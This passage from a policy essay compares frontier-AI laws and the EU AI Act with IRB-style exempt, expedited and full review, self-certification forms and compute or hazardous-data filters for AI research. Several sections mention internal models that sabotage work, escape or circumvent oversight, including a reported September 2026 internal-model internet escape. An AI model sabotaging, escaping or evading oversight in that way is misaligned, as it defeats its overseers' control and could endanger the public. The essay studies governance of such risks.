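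A joint training run above the threshold would be harder to classify. The university might have trained the model while the company "initiated" the training, which would make both frontier developers. Sponsorship alone would not make them affiliates, since one would have to control the other or a third party would have to control both. In New York, the university could claim its academic exemption, but the company would have no obvious right to it. UIDP, a network for university-industry partnerships, expects the Great American AI Act to affect universities through their research agreements. Companies could write safety duties into those agreements even where the law exempted the university.

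### When the danger comes before release

An exemption for work before release suits most research. A team might try twenty ways of training a model and discard nineteen. Making the team document the risks of each would be wasteful, because most of those models would never be used outside the experiment.

But companies also use their best models before they sell them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. A developer might use an unreleased model to write code for its successor, and give the model access to the company's computers, model weights and security systems. If the model sabotaged that work or escaped, the harm could begin years before the product reached the market. The internal OpenAI model that gained limited access to the internet in September 2026 is a milder example.

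Pistillo regards the AI Act's coverage of such models as an open question. His argument that it does cover them has five steps:

1. The company builds its model into a system, such as a coding agent that can run experiments.
2. When staff in the Union start using the agent, the company has put the system into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model inside that system then counts as placed on the market.
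4. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends, because the system is already in service.
5. Article 2(6) does not apply, because improving the next commercial model is product-oriented research.

The main objection is to step 3. The Act applies to *systems* that companies put into service, but to general-purpose *models* only when they reach the market, and a recital is a weak basis for treating internal use as a sale. Recital 97 also exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, although under the same recital the relevant obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk. Pistillo's reading is therefore most convincing for the most powerful models. A company whose staff used the agent only in California could still dispute step 2, unless colleagues in Europe relied on the agent's output.

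The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must describe how they use a model to develop others, and they must assess risk throughout a model's life, including before its release. But these commitments help only if the Act covers the model, and a company could keep its most capable model in-house indefinitely.

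The state laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. This is a better boundary than the EU's because it denies the largest developers an exemption for unreleased models without affecting a student with one GPU.

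It still leaves gaps. Automated research could change a lot in the three months between summaries, and the developer largely decides how to assess it. A start-up with billions in investment but few sales could also train a frontier model, use it only internally and stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. It would have to report critical safety incidents but would not need a framework or quarterly summaries. ARI's proposed test, which counts spending on training, would cover such a company.

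California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although harmful deception of the developer can count separately. OpenAI's September escape would probably not have qualified as a loss of control. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists AI that fully automates its own development among the problems California has yet to address.

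### Compute as a proxy for danger

A computing threshold lets ordinary researchers tell that they are exempt without applying to anyone. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, so a doctoral student with eight of them doesn't need a lawyer to confirm the exemption.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) explains why compute thresholds appeal to regulators. Compute is measurable, developers know roughly how much they will need before training starts, and large amounts require expensive hardware. But she calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can arrange their training to stay under a limit, better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute, and cheap changes after the main training run can give a model new abilities.

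Better algorithms quickly make a fixed computing threshold outdated. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A developer could then use about a ninth of the computing to reproduce a model that the law once covered, and the law would not apply to the new model. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would let more developers exceed the threshold with models that were no longer remarkable.

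The small biology laboratory shows a different weakness in these laws, which can miss risky research that uses little additional computing. Suppose the laboratory downloads an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses another 10^21 to fine-tune it on research about making pathogens more transmissible. The fine-tuning adds one part in 50,000, and the total remains well below the American threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines would generally treat the laboratory as the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the EU exemptions would protect the laboratory while it did purely scientific work or kept the model out of service.

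The result would probably be the same if the original model had used more than 10^26 operations. California and New York count the original training and later fine-tuning together when they define a frontier *model*. But they define a frontier *developer* as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, and the laboratory has not. Illinois leaves out those words, so its law is more open to argument. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models.

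Earlier bills covered some derivative models but would also have excluded the laboratory's model, which might cost a few hundred dollars to fine-tune. SB 1047 applied to fine-tuning that used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original RAISE Act covered models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

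An expert might learn nothing from the laboratory's fine-tuned model that she could not find in published papers, so the low computing cost does not prove that the project is dangerous. But if the fine-tuning did make a biological weapon easier to build, the low cost would not reduce the harm to victims.

De Mooy would keep a public threshold as a screen and combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and attention to how developers release their models. That is sensible for large companies, but the exemption would help ordinary researchers much less if every small team had to test its model for dangerous capabilities to find out whether the law applied.

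A more limited addition would cover models that developers deliberately train on specified hazardous material, however much computing the training takes. It would apply to the biology laboratory but not to a team that builds image classifiers. Legislators would have to list the material precisely, because a category as broad as "biology" would also cover protein-folding models and software that reads X-rays.

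## Sorting research into exempt, expedited and full review

A statute's threshold determines whether the law covers a project, but a review system must also decide how closely to examine each project it covers. IRBs do this with three tiers, which the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) offers as one model for other research rules. Its principle is that requirements should match the risk of the work, and that agencies can exempt activities with little risk. It is difficult, however, to find the risky projects without reading all the others.

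### The exempt categories

IRBs do much of their sorting with lists. The regulation, in the edition from HHS (2020), exempts eight kinds of research:

- normal teaching practice, if the study is unlikely to harm students' learning or the assessment of their teachers
- educational tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour
- brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree in advance
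- reuse of personal information or biological samples, for instance when they are public or when health privacy law already governs the research
- federal studies of public benefit programmes
- taste tests and consumer studies of safe food
- storage of identifiable information or samples for later research, if the people they came from gave broad consent to future studies
- research that uses this stored material

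Most of these categories have conditions. A survey qualifies if the records do not identify anyone, or if a leak could not expose people to prosecution or damage their finances, careers, education or reputation. The exemption also depends on who the subjects are. A survey of adults may be exempt while the same survey of ten-year-olds is not, and none of the categories covers research aimed at prisoners.

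A survey that fails both conditions can still be exempt after *limited review*, in which the board's chair or a designated reviewer checks only privacy and confidentiality. For example, a researcher might interview nurses about their mistakes and keep their names with the transcripts. The nurses could lose their jobs if the transcripts leaked, but the study is exempt if the reviewer finds that the researcher will protect the data adequately.

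Walch-Patterson (2020) points out in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* that the rule gives little detail on what "adequately" means. A reviewer who receives a vague protocol can ask for more information or move the study up to expedited review, but either option takes time that the exemption was supposed to save.

In 2015 the federal departments proposed a fourth tier, "exclusions", which would have needed no review at all. They dropped it after commenters asked who would decide that a project was excluded and how to document the decision. Walch-Patterson thinks the new tier might have made the rules clearer but might also have added confusion. The idea deserves another look for ordinary machine learning research, because even a short exemption form would be a new burden on people who currently fill in nothing.

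### Expedited and full review

The federal list of research eligible for expedited review (HHS, 1998) has nine categories. Some are precise. Under one, researchers may draw up to 550 ml of blood over eight weeks, no more than twice a week, from a healthy, non-pregnant adult who weighs at least 110 pounds. The list includes magnetic resonance imaging but not X-rays. Other categories are broad, and the one for research on individual or group behaviour could include most of psychology.

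A procedure on the expedited review list can still pose more than minimal risk, depending on the topic of the study. Interviews are on the list, but a study that interviews people about tax evasion could get someone prosecuted. That study qualifies for expedited review only if the researcher's safeguards reduce the privacy risk to a minimal level. SACHRP's *Recommendations on the Expedited Review List* would instead start from the presumption that a study on the list poses minimal risk.

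Everything else goes to the full board. A speaker quoted in JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* called the full committee the "generic pathway" for review. This is a cautious default for medicine, where nobody can list every dangerous procedure in advance. It would work badly for AI, because research is supposed to produce unfamiliar projects, and they would get the strictest review just for being unfamiliar.

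The revised Common Rule also requires fewer repeat reviews. Before January 2019, boards had to review all ongoing non-exempt research at least once a year. They no longer have to do so for studies eligible for expedited review. According to Michigan State University, a board that still wants to review such a study annually must document its decision.

This puts the burden of justification on the board, which is a useful but incomplete check on creep. In its *2018 Requirements FAQs*, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the boards, advises them to use their discretion to keep annual review for two kinds of study. One is research that has enrolled nobody and revealed no additional risks.

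### Results at the veterans' hospitals

Loosening the tiers reduced the amount of review. *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) draws on audits from 107 to 109 Department of Veterans Affairs research facilities between 2016 and 2024. By 2024, 77% of active protocols came under the revised rule.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
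| Active protocols that were exempt | 6.1% | 6.2% | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Audited protocols that needed continuing review | 83.2% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 46.9% |
| Serious, unexpected, research-related adverse events per 100 audited protocols | 0.39 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Required consent missing | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.39% | 0.12% |
| Required privacy authorisation missing | 0.56% | 0.66% | 1.43% | 0.85% |

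Tsan credits the revised rule with reducing the burden of low-risk studies. The two new exempt categories, for stored material, probably contributed little. Walch-Patterson doubted that they would ever be practical, because an institution would have to track everyone who refused consent. She expected the rewritten category for existing information to help more, since it allows hospitals to exempt many studies that use medical records.

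Tsan also concludes that the rule appeared to weaken the protection of research subjects. Serious adverse events showed no significant trend, but missing consent quadrupled between 2016 and 2024, and missing privacy authorisations rose by about half. He had earlier suspected that the COVID-19 pandemic was the cause, but because the problems continued after 2022, he now holds the rule largely responsible. He suggests that the difficulty of implementing it distracted institutions from protecting their subjects.

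The consent figures don't support this well. Missing consent had already reached 0.11% in 2018, before the rule took effect, so almost all of the increase came too early for the rule to have caused it. The auditors found 85 missing consents that year and 84 in 2024. The rate peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, then fell to 0.06% in 2022 even as the share of protocols under the new rule rose from 48% to 61%, which would be hard to explain if the rule were causing the failures.

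There was also no control group to show what would have happened under the old rule, because every VA facility switched at the same time. The measure covers only studies that still required consent, so it is a poor test of exempting the others. Removing simple studies could raise the failure rate among those left without anyone becoming more careless. Cox (2025), a medical ethicist who reviewed Tsan's paper, wrote that the non-compliance "seems to be independent of the rule change".

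Tsan's case is a little stronger on privacy authorisations, which were missing more often in 2024 than in 2018, but that rate was already rising before the rule. His remaining measure, research that continued after a board's approval had lapsed, is based on only zero to three protocols a year.

The VA record is good evidence that rewriting a list can remove a lot of review within a few years, but it is only weak evidence that the change was safe. The auditors counted between 13 and 39 serious events a year, so few that a moderate increase could go unnoticed. The boards also decided which events were related to research, so harm in an exempt study might never have been counted.

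### Screening for rare dangers

Even a good reviewer will struggle to sort projects when very few of them are dangerous. Suppose researchers propose 10,000 AI projects in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. An office reads a form about each project and correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous projects and 95% of the harmless ones.

The office flags 19 of the 20 dangerous projects. It also flags 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones, or 5%. In total, 518 projects then go to full review, and more than 96% of them are harmless.

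Now suppose that a bright-line filter comes first, a factual rule that researchers can apply without anyone's opinion, such as whether a project uses data on a published list. The office then screens only the 500 projects that the filter leaves, which include 18 of the dangerous ones.

| | Screen everything | Filter, then screen |
|---|---|---|
| Forms to read | 10,000 | 500 |
| Projects flagged for full review | 518 | about 41 |
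| Dangerous projects flagged | 19 | about 17 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 1 | about 3 |

The filter cuts full reviews by more than 90% and raises the share of flagged projects that are dangerous to about two in five. However, two additional dangerous projects go unexamined. If either could kill thousands of people, the 477 extra reviews might be worth doing.

However, the comparison makes screening everything look better than it is, because it assumes that reviewers stay 95% accurate through 10,000 forms. People who almost never see a dangerous project may stop looking carefully. A smaller pool also lets the office be more cautious. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous projects but wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. With the filter, it would flag about 114 projects for full review and miss about two dangerous ones. Without the filter, it would flag more than 2,000.

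The office could also miss fewer dangerous projects by adding a second narrow filter. Suppose this filter brings in 300 more projects, including one of the two dangerous ones that the original filter left out. At the original 95% accuracy, the office would flag about 57 projects in total and miss about two dangerous ones. It would catch roughly one more dangerous project with sixteen more reviews, a far better ratio than it would get by screening everything.

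All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many AI projects are dangerous. By this arithmetic, a few narrow filters are still better than a general instruction to look for risk, provided the filters catch most of the dangerous projects.

### Filtering by hazardous data

The obvious criteria for sorting AI research are computing power, hazardous subject matter, the model's capability and its access to live systems. A compute threshold, like those in statutes, is easy to apply before training but misses fine-tuning that uses little compute. A filter for hazardous subject matter can catch small projects if someone can define the hazard precisely enough.

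Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, make the most detailed attempt. They sort newly created biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Unrestricted, with optional monitoring |
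| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and evasion of detection, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
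| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model on the most hazardous material, they could not take its weights out.

There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When several of Bloomfield's co-authors fine-tuned it on human viruses, its predictions improved, including its predictions of which COVID-19 variants would escape immunity.

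But the levels are based on the assumption that a model mostly learns what its data directly describes. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach generalises, models trained on BDL-1 data could gain abilities that the scheme associates with BDL-3, and the levels would need revision. The higher levels also cover only viral data, so data on dangerous bacteria would fall into BDL-0.

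Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules that leave little to local judgement, a lesson they draw partly from IRBs. They criticise existing policies on dangerous biology for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, yet they use the same phrase in their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4. They recognise that the definitions are unfinished and propose an expert board to turn them into lists of viral families, data types and quantities. Until those lists exist, the scheme is closer to a set of principles than to a set of objective rules.

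### Filtering by influence on the world

Another approach looks at how close an AI system is to affecting anyone. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, divide projects into three stages:

1. **Discovery.** Researchers train the system, usually on existing data, and nobody acts on its output.
2. **Validation.** People examine or rate the output, but it must not influence real decisions.
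3. **Real-world use.** The output affects what happens to people, and the project gets the strictest review.

For a model that predicts which students will struggle, training on old records belongs to the first stage. Asking advisers whether its scores for past students look sensible belongs to the second. The project reaches the third stage once advisers use the scores to decide whom to help. It then needs a way for people to override the system, ongoing monitoring with set points for intervention, and a plan for shutting the system down. Before any of this, the researchers must state the system's purpose, the people and setting it is meant for, and the decisions it may not be used to make.

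Whether an AI system influences a real decision is a clearer trigger for closer review than a general judgement about whether AI is risky. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes first-stage work on de-identified data as generally eligible for exempt or expedited review. The University of Washington bases its guidance largely on an earlier version of the framework and on the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), which also ties review to the stage of development.

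Eto and colleagues report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted their framework, and that reviewers feel more confident using it. They do not show that it improves decisions or protects anyone, and they criticize an earlier AI review scheme tested at the VA for the same gap. The framework could also add work for harmless projects. Boards using it are asked to examine the scientific design of first-stage projects, and Eto and colleagues count annual review of some of these projects as a benefit.

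For catastrophic risk, the main problem is that danger may arise before the third stage. A model that helps design pathogens could be dangerous as soon as someone copies it, even if no hospital uses it. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September 2026 was still internal. A filter for this kind of danger should therefore depend on what the system can reach during the experiment, such as an open network, a company's code or the passwords to its computers, as well as on whether anyone relies on its output.

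### Four projects

The value of combining filters is clearest when they meet particular projects:

| Project | Large compute | Hazardous data | High capability | Live access | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study of a small model | No | No | No | No | Exempt |
| New optimiser, tested on standard benchmarks | No | No | No | No | Exempt |
| Fine-tuning a biology model on BDL-3 data | No | Yes | Possibly | No | Full |
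| Frontier agent that trains its successor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Full |

Because the compute filter misses the pathogen project and the data filter misses the agent, a project should go to review if it meets any of the filters and otherwise remain exempt. This reverses the IRB default, under which a study goes to the full board unless it fits a listed exception.

The interpretability study is the easy case. The researcher examines how a small, harmless model computes its answers, and a committee would have nothing useful to add.

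The *optimiser* is a little harder to classify, because a faster way to train models could eventually help someone build a dangerous one. But so could better chips, cleaner data or a good textbook. No reviewer could predict which of a hundred optimisers would matter, and reviewing all of them would bring back the flood of false alarms. If a frontier developer later used the optimiser in a very large training run, the compute filter would apply to that run.

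The review tier for the *pathogen project* should depend on the data it uses. Fine-tuning on BDL-0 data, such as wheat genomes, should stay exempt. Fine-tuning on BDL-1 data could go to expedited review, in which one specialist checks how the team will store the data and whether it will release the model. Fine-tuning on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should go to full review, however little the project costs.

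The term *agent* needs the most careful definition. A student's script that tries different settings for a tiny model on a disconnected laptop could fit the phrase "trains its successor", but it should be exempt. A project should get full review when its agent is highly capable and can also change a frontier developer's training code or use the developer's computers without close supervision. Not every small team would need to run its own tests for the capability filter. A project could take its rating from published tests by the underlying model's developer, unless the team deliberately trained the model for a hazardous ability.

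An agent's tier can also become outdated during the project. The National Academies committee advises continued checks for new information that would change a risk rating, and in the agent project such information could emerge within days. An annual review would be too slow for that project and pointless for the optimiser. It would be better to repeat the review after a specified change, such as a large improvement on a dangerous-capability test or new permission to use the internet.

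## Who decides that a project is exempt

Under self-certification, the researcher decides whether her project fits an exempt category, records her reasons and starts work. Alternatively, an office or board reads a description of the project and decides for her. Most American universities prefer to have an office decide. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* tells researchers that an exempt study is still "not exempt from IRB submission".

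HHS explains in its guidance that the Common Rule does not specify who may decide that a project is exempt, and does not require anyone but the investigator to take part. It requires only that the decision be accurate. OHRP nevertheless recommends that investigators not decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest, since an exemption could let them start recruiting sooner.

The same guidance describes a kind of self-certification that OHRP would accept. A university could write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for some of the exempt categories, where certain answers would clearly make a project exempt. The researcher would file the checklist with an office and could begin at once, before anyone had read it.

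Universities that leave the decision to an office often cite OHRP's recommendation, as Georgetown and the University of Oregon do. Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* asks researchers to assess their own studies, but staff then verify the answers. The University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval* (2026) gives its research integrity office "exclusive authority" over exempt studies. Purdue University also bars investigators from deciding entirely on their own, but its policy would let the IRB design a self-certification procedure with safeguards.

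Fear of sanctions is another reason for caution. HHS has the final say on whether a study it funds is exempt, so a researcher's mistake can put her university in breach of the rules. OHRP's *Types of Determinations* (2009) publicly lists institutions where non-exempt research went ahead without proper approval.

Some universities let researchers decide whether a project counts as human-subjects research at all, which is an earlier and arguably harder decision than whether it is exempt. Brown University's *Human Subjects Research Self-Determination Tool* (2021) lets researchers make this decision, and they normally submit nothing if they conclude that the project doesn't count.

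### The abandoned decision tool

In September 2015 the federal departments proposed an online tool that would determine whether a study was exempt. According to HHS, the departments would presume that the tool's answer was right if the researcher had entered accurate information. This would have given universities a safe harbor, so they could have let researchers use the tool without worrying that the government would later penalize the university for the result.

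The proposal left each university free to ignore the tool or restrict who used it. Without the tool, someone who knew the exempt categories would have had to decide, and the departments generally expected that person not to be the investigator. Universities would also have had to keep a record of every exemption.

The Federal Register reports about 280 comments on the idea, about evenly split between support and opposition. Supporters hoped for faster decisions, and some complained of long waits for their IRBs to confirm an exemption. Opponents objected to the conflict of interest and feared that researchers would enter misleading answers. Others thought the proposed categories were so nuanced that even experienced IRB staff might struggle with them, and doubted that the tool would protect anyone against third-party lawsuits.

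A large majority of commenters also said they couldn't properly judge a tool they hadn't seen. The departments accepted this point in the final rule of 2017 and did not adopt the proposal "at this time". They also dropped the record-keeping requirement. They still believed a well-tested tool could work and promised to seek comments again if they developed one.

The departments had asked people to approve software that did not exist, so the episode is little evidence for or against self-certification. The National Institutes of Health offers an online tool but warns researchers not to use it as the "sole determination of exemption", according to Advarra's *NIH Decision Tool Updated to Incorporate Revised Common Rule*. The tool's answer gives a university no protection, so the university still has the same reason to check every study itself.

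### How often researchers and offices get it wrong

The best evidence on self-certification comes from a 2014–2017 pilot. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions, built an automated questionnaire, or "wizard", from OHRP's decision charts. Investigators at ten universities ran 542 cases through it, and each university's IRB independently reviewed the same cases. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, written by people who worked on the wizard, describes the results.

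Investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average to answer the questions and get a decision. The wizard fully processed 264 cases, and its decisions matched the IRB's in 81% of them. It flagged roughly 30% of all cases for features that might need a closer look, such as child participants or an instructor studying her own students. It flagged another 120 cases because the answers suggested that investigators struggled with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

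The wizard's developers suggest that agreement might have reached 94% after adjusting for two kinds of disagreement. In at least 10 cases the university had set stricter criteria than the regulations required, and in up to 23 the investigator had misunderstood an exempt category. Adjusting only for the stricter criteria is reasonable and gives agreement of about 85%. The misunderstandings should count as errors, because they are the danger of self-certification.

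These figures are based on the assumption that the IRB's decision is correct, which it may not be. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) checked 313 approved protocols against OHRP's charts. The boards had chosen the right level of review for 97.8% of the protocols that went to the full board, but for only 75% of the exempt ones. Ten of the 60 exempt protocols should have had IRB review, and four of those needed the full board.

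Hall and colleagues conclude that exempt protocols need more scrutiny. Their sample is small, so the true share of wrongly exempted protocols could plausibly be between about 9% and 28%. The IRBs were probably wrong in some of the cases where their decisions differed from the wizard's result. The two studies don't show whether researchers with a good questionnaire make more errors than an office does.

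The pilot exposed one serious fault in the wizard, which did not adequately screen for sensitive topics, such as crime or drug use, in studies that might identify participants. The developers added questions to send those studies to the IRB, moved the disqualifying questions to the start, and limited the tool to surveys, interviews, classroom research and existing data.

Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) describes a similar system in regular use. The researcher answers closed questions, and she and her department chair sign the form. If the answers qualify, she receives an exemption by email without anyone reviewing the study first. As a temporary check, she must also submit a written description, and the university revokes the exemption if the description contradicts her answers. Researchers cannot use the wizard if they have a conflict of interest, or for externally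 funded research or studies of vulnerable groups. Iowa State's guidance gives no error rate.

Universities can also cut the work that follows an exemption. The University of Georgia's *Streamlined IRB process updates* (2026) announced in February that exempt studies no longer needed submissions for changes to the research team, self-assessments after approval, or the formal closure of projects that had run for more than a year. A short note in the file is now enough for team changes and closures. The university expects the changes to save researchers and staff a combined 700 hours a year.

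That is about a third of one full-time job across a large university. The saving is modest, but it doesn't remove any check on whether a study is exempt.

### The Johns Hopkins checklist study

Even an office's decision may not protect a university. In 2003 Peter Pronovost and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins planned a study to reduce infections in Michigan's intensive care units. Part of it was a checklist for doctors inserting catheters into large veins. According to The Hospitalist, the checklist had five steps that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already identified as effective, including hand washing and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine. Relias Media's *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse; landmark prevention program shut down* reports that the programme reached 108 intensive care units and reduced these infections by 66%.

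Pronovost asked the Johns Hopkins IRB for an exemption, and the board granted one under a different category from the one he requested. After the results came out, a reader complained to OHRP that the team had not sought IRB review.

OHRP (2007) told Johns Hopkins in July that the study had never been exempt. The IRB had used the exemption for existing data and records, but the researchers were testing an intervention, and their data did not exist when they applied. OHRP also found that the university had failed to ensure that the study met the rules on informed consent. OHRP counted both the patients and the staff who treated them as research subjects.

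By November, according to a further letter from OHRP (2007), Johns Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project until the IRB approved it. The university was also going back through all its quality-improvement proposals that sought federal money, and would not accept an application for exempt status for any that had wrongly escaped review. In December, the surgeon Atul Gawande called OHRP's action "bizarre and dangerous" in the *New York Times* (Relias Media, *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*).

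OHRP later allowed the work to continue. Its director, Ivor Pritchard, told The Hospitalist that the Michigan hospitals had adopted the checklist as standard practice, so using it was no longer research on their patients. Hospitals could use the checklist freely because the disputed study had shown that it worked.

OHRP was probably right that the study did not count as a study of existing records, since it changed how doctors treated patients. But we can learn little from that mistake about how dangerous the study was. Pronovost says in *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs* that applying for expedited review would have been "a trivial difference in work". When the team applied for it, the IRB quickly approved the study.

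The obvious lesson for a university is to protect itself by choosing the stricter tier whenever the category is in doubt, even for a harmless study. But the case is a poor argument for having an office decide, since an office did decide and chose the wrong category.

### When an office's check is worth its cost

Researchers can wrongly exempt their own projects through misunderstanding or dishonesty. Misunderstanding is common. There was confusion in the wizard pilot, and many universities told the federal departments that investigators have trouble judging whether a leak could expose a participant to prosecution or a lawsuit. An experienced administrator can catch such mistakes, but clearer questions can also prevent them.

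An office is less useful against dishonesty because it usually decides from the researcher's own description, and someone prepared to lie on a checklist can also lie in a protocol. Some commenters made this point in 2015 in reply to fears that people would game the decision tool. An office may do better when a researcher describes a borderline study in the most favourable terms, because a sceptical reader can ask for details.

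The time an office takes to check a project varies. Illinois State University's *IRB Levels of Review* gives an average of about three days for an exempt determination, which most researchers could tolerate. The demand on staff attention may matter more. Molly Klote, a former OHRP director, complained in an article on JD Supra that offices waste effort on "endless debates over exemption categories" when they should be monitoring high-risk studies.

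If a check takes three hours of staff and researcher time and corrects a wrong exemption in one project out of 50, the university spends 150 hours on each correction. That time is well spent if the correction stops someone from interviewing undocumented immigrants without protecting their names, but not if it only moves a hand-washing study to a different form. Self-certification therefore makes sense where a mistake would do little harm, even if researchers make somewhat more mistakes than an office would.

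### A signed form for AI research

Most machine learning researchers would have no need for a self-certification form, but it would be useful to teams near a boundary, such as biologists who fine-tune models on viral data. Filing could be optional, as the 2015 tool would have been, with a safe harbor as the reason to do it. The form might ask:

- Will you train a model with more computing than the legal threshold?
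- Is any of your training data on the published list of hazardous data?
- Has the developer of your underlying model reported that it exceeds a listed danger threshold?
- Will you deliberately train the model for an ability on the list of hazardous abilities?
- Will the system be able to change a frontier developer's training code, or use its computers, without a person approving each action?

A researcher who could truthfully answer "no" to every question would sign the form, file it and start work. Any "yes" would send the project to a reviewer. The questions are factual because a researcher can slant her opinion of a risk much more easily than she can misreport what is in her training data. A question such as "Could this work plausibly help someone build a weapon?" would lead to wishful answers from careless researchers and needless referrals from anxious ones.

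The safe harbor should cover the university as well as the researcher, or the university will insist on its own check. Suppose a student checks the hazardous data list, finds that her dataset isn't on it and files the form. Six months later the regulator adds the dataset. She should need a review before she continues to use the data, but neither she nor her university should be penalized for the work she has already done. The same should apply if she misread an ambiguous entry in good faith.

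Researchers who knowingly give a false answer should face serious penalties, such as losing a grant or access to controlled data. Only the people responsible should be penalized, and unrelated projects at the same institution should be allowed to continue. Random checks of the forms would help deter false answers. If honest mistakes were also punished, cautious researchers would answer "yes" whenever unsure, and reviewers would again spend their time on harmless work.

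Self-certification is unsuitable for the most dangerous projects. An employee of a frontier developer might face much stronger pressure than a psychologist to declare an experiment safe, especially just before a product launch. If the experiment let a model escape or helped someone make a pathogen, a penalty afterwards would not undo the damage. When the potential harm is that severe, an expensive check could be worthwhile even if it reduced errors only slightly.

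Machine learning already has a widely used self-report. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with their papers. In it, they answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to whether they obtained IRB approval, or an equivalent, for research with human subjects. Since most machine learning papers involve no human subjects, "not applicable" should be by far the most common answer.

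A large number of "not applicable" answers is not evidence that authors are careless or that their answers are accurate. Suppose 60 of 1,000 papers involve human subjects, and authors wrongly answer "not applicable" for 20 of them. Of the 960 "not applicable" answers, 98% would be correct, yet the checklist would have missed a third of the papers it was meant to find. Only comparing the answers with the papers would reveal these errors.

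The checklist also comes too late to work as an exemption form, because authors complete it when they submit a finished paper. Its IRB question concerns human subjects, so a team that trained a model to design more transmissible viruses could truthfully answer "not applicable".

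## One central review instead of many local ones

A study that runs at several hospitals may need approval from each hospital's board. If one board wants a different consent form, the researchers may have to take the new version back to the other boards, and any of them can ask for something else. The study then starts late, or sites use different versions of the study.

### One protocol at 66 centres

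A European study of traumatic brain injury shows how much boards can differ. Its researchers planned to observe patients and collect scans, blood and DNA, and submitted the same protocol for 66 centres in 18 countries. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) reports that the median centre waited 114 days for the approvals it needed. Waits ranged from one day at centres in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at a centre in Britain.

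No board rejected the study, but the boards disagreed about how to classify it. Reviewers in 14 countries called it observational. Those in France and Hungary called it interventional, the Dutch called it observational with diagnostic interventions, and the Serbian board called it both observational and interventional.

American boards have differed in similar ways over a study of how to improve hospital care. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, report that 12 of 14 boards used expedited review and two held a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites had to document participants' consent. The boards took only 14 days on average, but local researchers had taken 45 days to submit their applications. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and conflicting readings of the rules may have caused the delay in submitting.

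Replacing local boards with a central one seems the obvious remedy, but the European results are discouraging:

| Route to approval | Centres with data | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Local board only | 10 | 50 |
| Central board, valid nationwide | 16 | 98 |
| Central board, then a brief local check at other centres | 15 | 104 |
| Central board, then a full local review at other centres | 17 | 189 |

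Each country used only one of these routes, so the gap between local and central review may reflect national differences. Local boards could also work in parallel. The table is more useful as a warning against central review that leaves local reviews in place, which took almost twice as long as a central approval valid nationwide.

### The single-IRB rules in the United States

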